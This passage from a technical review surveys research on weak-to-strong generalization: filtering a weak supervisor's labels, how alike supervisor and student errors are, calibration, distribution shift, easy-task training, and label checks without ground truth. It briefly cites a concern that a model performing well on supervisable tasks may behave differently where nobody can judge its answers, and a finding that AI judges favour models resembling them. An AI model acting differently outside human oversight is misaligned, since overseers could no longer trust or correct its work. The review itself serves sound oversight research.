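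In their two-stage solution, the student first trains on the questions that pass the filter. It then answers the questions the filter removed, which it may now handle better than its supervisor, and the researchers keep its most consistent answers. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets.

| Supervisor and student | Test | All weak labels | After filtering | With hard questions restored |
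|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 18.2% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Most of the improvement came from filtering. Restoring hard questions added six right answers on the 500 MATH problems in one comparison and three in the other, which could be chance. The evidence on GSM8K is better, because the Llama student gained 0.7 to 1.9 points across all four filter thresholds. When the researchers restored the questions without checking the student's consistency, the gain disappeared.

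The paper's headline figure for Llama on GSM8K is an increase from 7% to 120% in the performance gap recovered. This sounds much larger than the change in accuracy because the reported scores imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling, so each extra point of accuracy equals about 18% of the gap.

Consistency checks cannot detect a mistake that the supervisor makes every time. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) therefore trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether its answer is right. Training the network requires true labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same format. The researchers compared this method with other ways of choosing the same number of weak labels. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 students supervised by Qwen3-0.6B.

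| Labels used for training | General knowledge, 14B student | Chess puzzles, 4B student | Chess puzzles, 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 86.0% | 27.0% | 38.1% |
| Labels the supervisor was most confident in | 85.7% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| Labels the trained network trusted most | 87.1% | 35.4% | 44.1% |
| True labels | 87.0% | 36.3% | 39.9% |

The trained filter usually did best among the weak labels, though plain confidence beat it for the 4B chess student. Of the chess moves the filter kept, 95% were right, even though the supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. A supervisor that is weak overall can therefore still provide a clean training set if something can pick out its few good answers.

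The 14B chess student did better with trusted weak labels than with the same number of true ones, mainly because the filter chose better puzzles. Replacing the kept moves with the official answers gave almost the same score (43.6%). The method worked less well with OLMo 2 models, where a 13B chess student scored 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with true ones.

### Tasks with an easy cue and a hard cue

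Some tasks that the weak model can label may teach the student to solve tasks that the weak model can't label. Suppose a weak model labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by their star rating and can't recognise sarcasm. It will label a sarcastic one-star review correctly because of the rating. A student trained on such reviews may learn to recognise sarcasm in reviews that have no star rating.

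Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, call the share of tasks that contain both an easy and a hard cue the overlap density. To find these tasks, they first set aside the ones on which the weak model has low confidence, which probably contain only a hard cue. They then search the rest for tasks whose internal representations are most similar to those of the tasks they set aside.

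They tested the idea on 19 datasets, with a 0.5B Qwen model supervising Llama 3 8B, and varied the proportion of overlap tasks in the training data. The student's accuracy generally rose with that proportion. With few overlap tasks, the student could do worse than its supervisor, and with many, it approached the accuracy it would have reached by training on true labels. In a simulation where the researchers knew which cues each task contained, most of the improvement was on tasks with only the hard cue.

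This suggests that, among the tasks the supervisor can label reliably, a team should favour those that most resemble the tasks it can't label reliably, rather than those it finds easiest. However, the method for finding them can fail when the supervisor is confidently wrong on a hard task, because that task stays in the pool and may look like a good example of overlap.

The student may also have learned the hard cue already. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for a simple neural network that a student can learn an easy, task-specific feature from its teacher while keeping a harder one from its earlier training. In that case the supervisor's easy labels are enough, because the student only needs to learn what the task is.

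### Supervisors that make different mistakes

How much the student benefits also depends on how similar its mistakes are to the supervisor's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion. They tested each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar the two models' answers were, after subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

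The student gained more when its supervisor was less similar to it. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. With that control, similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% of the variation without it. Similarity is therefore a modest predictor, and the experiment does not show that making two models less alike would increase the gain.

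On average, the students scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% after, while their supervisors scored 79.2%. The supervisors were smaller than the students but started out more accurate because they had already trained on the task. Students trained on true labels scored 86.3%.

Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels got right, but not both. When only the student trained on true labels was right, the weakly supervised student was also right 71.9% of the time, so it had not simply copied its supervisor. When only the supervisor was right, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute these correct answers to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor. Some may be due to chance, because two training runs of the same model often disagree on borderline questions.

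A weaker model's difficulty ranking carries over best to a stronger model when both find the same tasks hard, but a weaker supervisor can teach a student more when their strengths differ. If the student can already solve every task the supervisor gets right, the supervisor's labels can still show it what the task is, but they can't teach it new answers.

Such supervisors may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BBH, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty does not explain the trend. The models were all available by early 2025, and the pattern may differ for newer ones.

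Using another model to check the labels has the same problem. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy.

### Overconfident supervisors and unfamiliar data

Filtering by confidence works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and training on weak labels can affect this in the student too. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far the student's confidence calibration can differ from the supervisor's. For tasks with two possible answers, it amounts to

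difference in calibration error ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)),

where d is the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If d is 0.01, their calibration errors can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If d is 0.05, they can differ by 22. A student that copies an overconfident supervisor closely will therefore be overconfident too, but the formula says little about a student that has moved even modestly away from its supervisor.

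In experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models judging which of two replies was more harmless, larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. As the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose, so a better supervisor doesn't guarantee a student whose confidence a team can trust. The two-stage method uses the student's consistency to decide which hard questions to restore, so the team should set a new threshold for the student instead of reusing the supervisor's.

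Labels can also become unreliable when the data are unfamiliar to the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label images with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

The proposed remedy uses several supervisors. The student trains first on images that they all label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as it trains on the full set. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any true labels. In the basic version, the supervisors differ only in the random numbers that start their training, so they may make the same mistakes. Another version used supervisors with different designs and training data, which is a better safeguard against this.

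### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce students with very different accuracy, because a student does not inherit every kind of error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn by linear methods, such as a linear layer on top of fixed activations. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern the student can represent.

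They also show that a team may need true labels to tell these situations apart. Suppose each task has three features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

| True answer | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

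Training makes the student worse than its supervisor if the true answer is the one in the top row, and better if it is the one in the bottom row. The tasks, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are the same in both rows, so even unlimited unlabelled data would not show which row applies.

A small number of true labels can be enough to choose how much weight to give each of m supervisors, because at most m − 1 quantities are unknown, however large the student is. The number of labels needed also depends on how noisy they are and how close the candidates are. These exact results do not apply to fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not linear. The warning against choosing a supervisor by accuracy alone probably does apply, given Goel and colleagues' results.

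### Training only on easy tasks

A team could avoid unreliable labels by supervising the student only on easy tasks and relying on it to generalise to hard ones. People or weak models can label easy tasks accurately, and nobody has to judge an answer they don't understand.

Some experiments support this, including Hase and colleagues' 2024 study of easy training data. Also in 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a model to evaluate solutions to easier maths problems, and its evaluations helped another model solve harder ones. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) attributes that success to evaluation being easier to learn than writing solutions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning improved results on the larger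 problems, and reinforcement learning worked best. But when the test presented the same procedure in a different form, the gains were close to zero or negative. The models had therefore generalised only to larger problems of a familiar kind.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Kordi and colleagues found that gains fade across difficulty gaps, and they cite a 2025 study in which the hardest examples gave the largest gains and easy ones gave very little.

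The chess experiment suggests that whether easier tasks help depends on the student's size. The filter in *Trust Functions* favoured easier puzzles, so the researchers also trained students on random weak labels with the filter's mix of difficulty. Compared with ordinary random labels, the easier mix raised the score of the 1.7B student, which was close to its supervisor's level, from 22.1% to 24.8%. It lowered the score of the 14B student, which was far above its supervisor's level, from 38.1% to 35.9%.

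He et al. compared easy and hard supervision directly. They split difficult maths problems into simpler subtasks and trained an 8B Llama model on solutions to either the subtasks or the full problems. Training on full solutions worked better, even when 90% of them had a wrong final answer. On MATH, the model trained on these solutions scored about 11 points higher than the one trained on subtask solutions with a 10% error rate.

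A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly sound steps, which probably explains this result. In a sample of wrong solutions from GPT-4o-mini, only 11.7% of the steps were faulty, compared with 40% for a version of Cohere's Command R. About nine in ten solutions from each model had a wrong final answer, but students trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions scored 44.8% on MATH, compared with 32.8% for those trained on Command R's. Dropping every solution with a wrong final answer may therefore discard useful reasoning. However, GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than the 8B student, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker supervisor's failed solutions would be as useful.

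*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects more broadly to relying on generalisation, because a model that performs well on tasks people can supervise may behave differently on research questions where nobody can reliably judge the answer. This is a serious problem for open-ended work. Supervising only easy tasks is more promising when the hard tasks are longer versions of the easy ones, or when the student only has to learn to recognise a good answer. It is a poor choice when hard tasks need ideas that never appear in easy ones.

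### A wrong order or a wrong cut-off

A supervisor trying to identify the tasks it can label may rank them badly by difficulty, or it may rank them well but misjudge where its own competence ends. In an invented example, two supervisors each sort 1,000 tasks from easiest to hardest, and both label 70% of them correctly.

| Position in the supervisor's own order | Supervisor A's labels right | Supervisor B's labels right |
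|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1–200 | 98% | 70% |
| Tasks 201–400 | 92% | 70% |
| Tasks 401–600 | 80% | 70% |
| Tasks 601–800 | 50% | 70% |
| Tasks 801–1,000 | 30% | 70% |

Supervisor A ranks the tasks well. If it predicts that it can label the first 800 reliably and a team trusts that prediction, 20% of the labels the team trains on will be wrong. Moving the cut-off to 400 reduces the error rate to 5%. The team needs to correct only the cut-off, and a modest sample of true labels from each band would be enough to do so.

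Asking a model to rate difficulty can at best rank the tasks. Supervisor B's ranking doesn't predict which of its labels are correct, so 30% of the labels the team keeps will be wrong wherever it puts the cut-off. The team needs a different signal, such as the supervisor's activations or another model's answers.

A filter that ranks labels well can still keep many wrong ones. *Trust Functions* describes filters trained for two maths collections, MATH and the harder Omni-MATH, each with a different supervisor. The filters ranked labels about equally well, scoring a right label above a wrong one 84% of the time on MATH and 83% on Omni-MATH. But 95% of the labels they kept on MATH were right, compared with 69% on Omni-MATH. This is probably because the supervisor produced far fewer right answers on the harder problems, so keeping a fixed number of labels meant accepting more wrong ones. A cut-off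 that works on easy tasks can therefore let through far too many wrong labels on hard ones.

The order can also be wrong. The same filters became less reliable when the researchers moved them from one type of task to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Checks without true labels

Rephrasing a question can expose unstable answers, but not mistakes the supervisor makes consistently. Comparing two supervisors' answers can reveal some of those mistakes, depending on how independent their errors are. Suppose two supervisors are each right on 80% of tasks that have two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the tasks, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If half of each supervisor's errors come from tasks that mislead both, they agree on 82% of the tasks, but only 86% of those answers are right. Judging reliability by how often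 supervisors agree would therefore favor the second pair, even though the answers they agree on are wrong more often. If models' mistakes do grow more alike with capability, agreement will become weaker evidence over time.

Another approach is to search for labels that fit together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), these were labels that a model could predict from all the others. Training on them matched training on true labels for GSM8K and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But labels can fit together without being true, as they would if a model labelled answers by how confident they sounded. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that prominent features unrelated to truth misled all the methods it studied, including some that train on easy tasks to judge hard ones. Combining several predictors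 helped only partly. The paper warns that without true labels, such failures could go unnoticed.

For some tasks, a program can check an answer even if nobody has written down the right one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a chess engine to examine moves that their filter accepted but the puzzle set marked as wrong. About two thirds still led to checkmate, so many of the apparent errors were good moves. Running code against tests can similarly check answers to programming tasks.

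A team can also rehearse the procedure on tasks whose answers it knows. It would choose a supervisor weak enough to find many of them hard, hide the answers, and set the filter using only the easier tasks. It would then reveal the answers to the harder tasks to see how far the error rate exceeded its estimate. This tests the procedure at a lower level of ability, so the team still has to assume that its estimate would be off by a similar amount for the real supervisor and student.

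Where these checks are not enough, the remaining option is to pay experts for a small sample of true labels on the hard tasks themselves. Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how to set a cut-off from such a sample. If n of the sampled tasks pass the filter and a share r of their labels are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 600 sampled tasks above the cut-off and 5% of their labels wrong, the upper limit is 10%. With 150 tasks, the limit would be 10% even if every label were right. In the researchers' demonstration, a limit of 10% meant keeping only 16% of the supervisor's labels. The formula applies to a cut-off chosen in advance, so a team that tries many cut-offs and picks the one that accepts the most labels needs a larger sample or a stricter limit.
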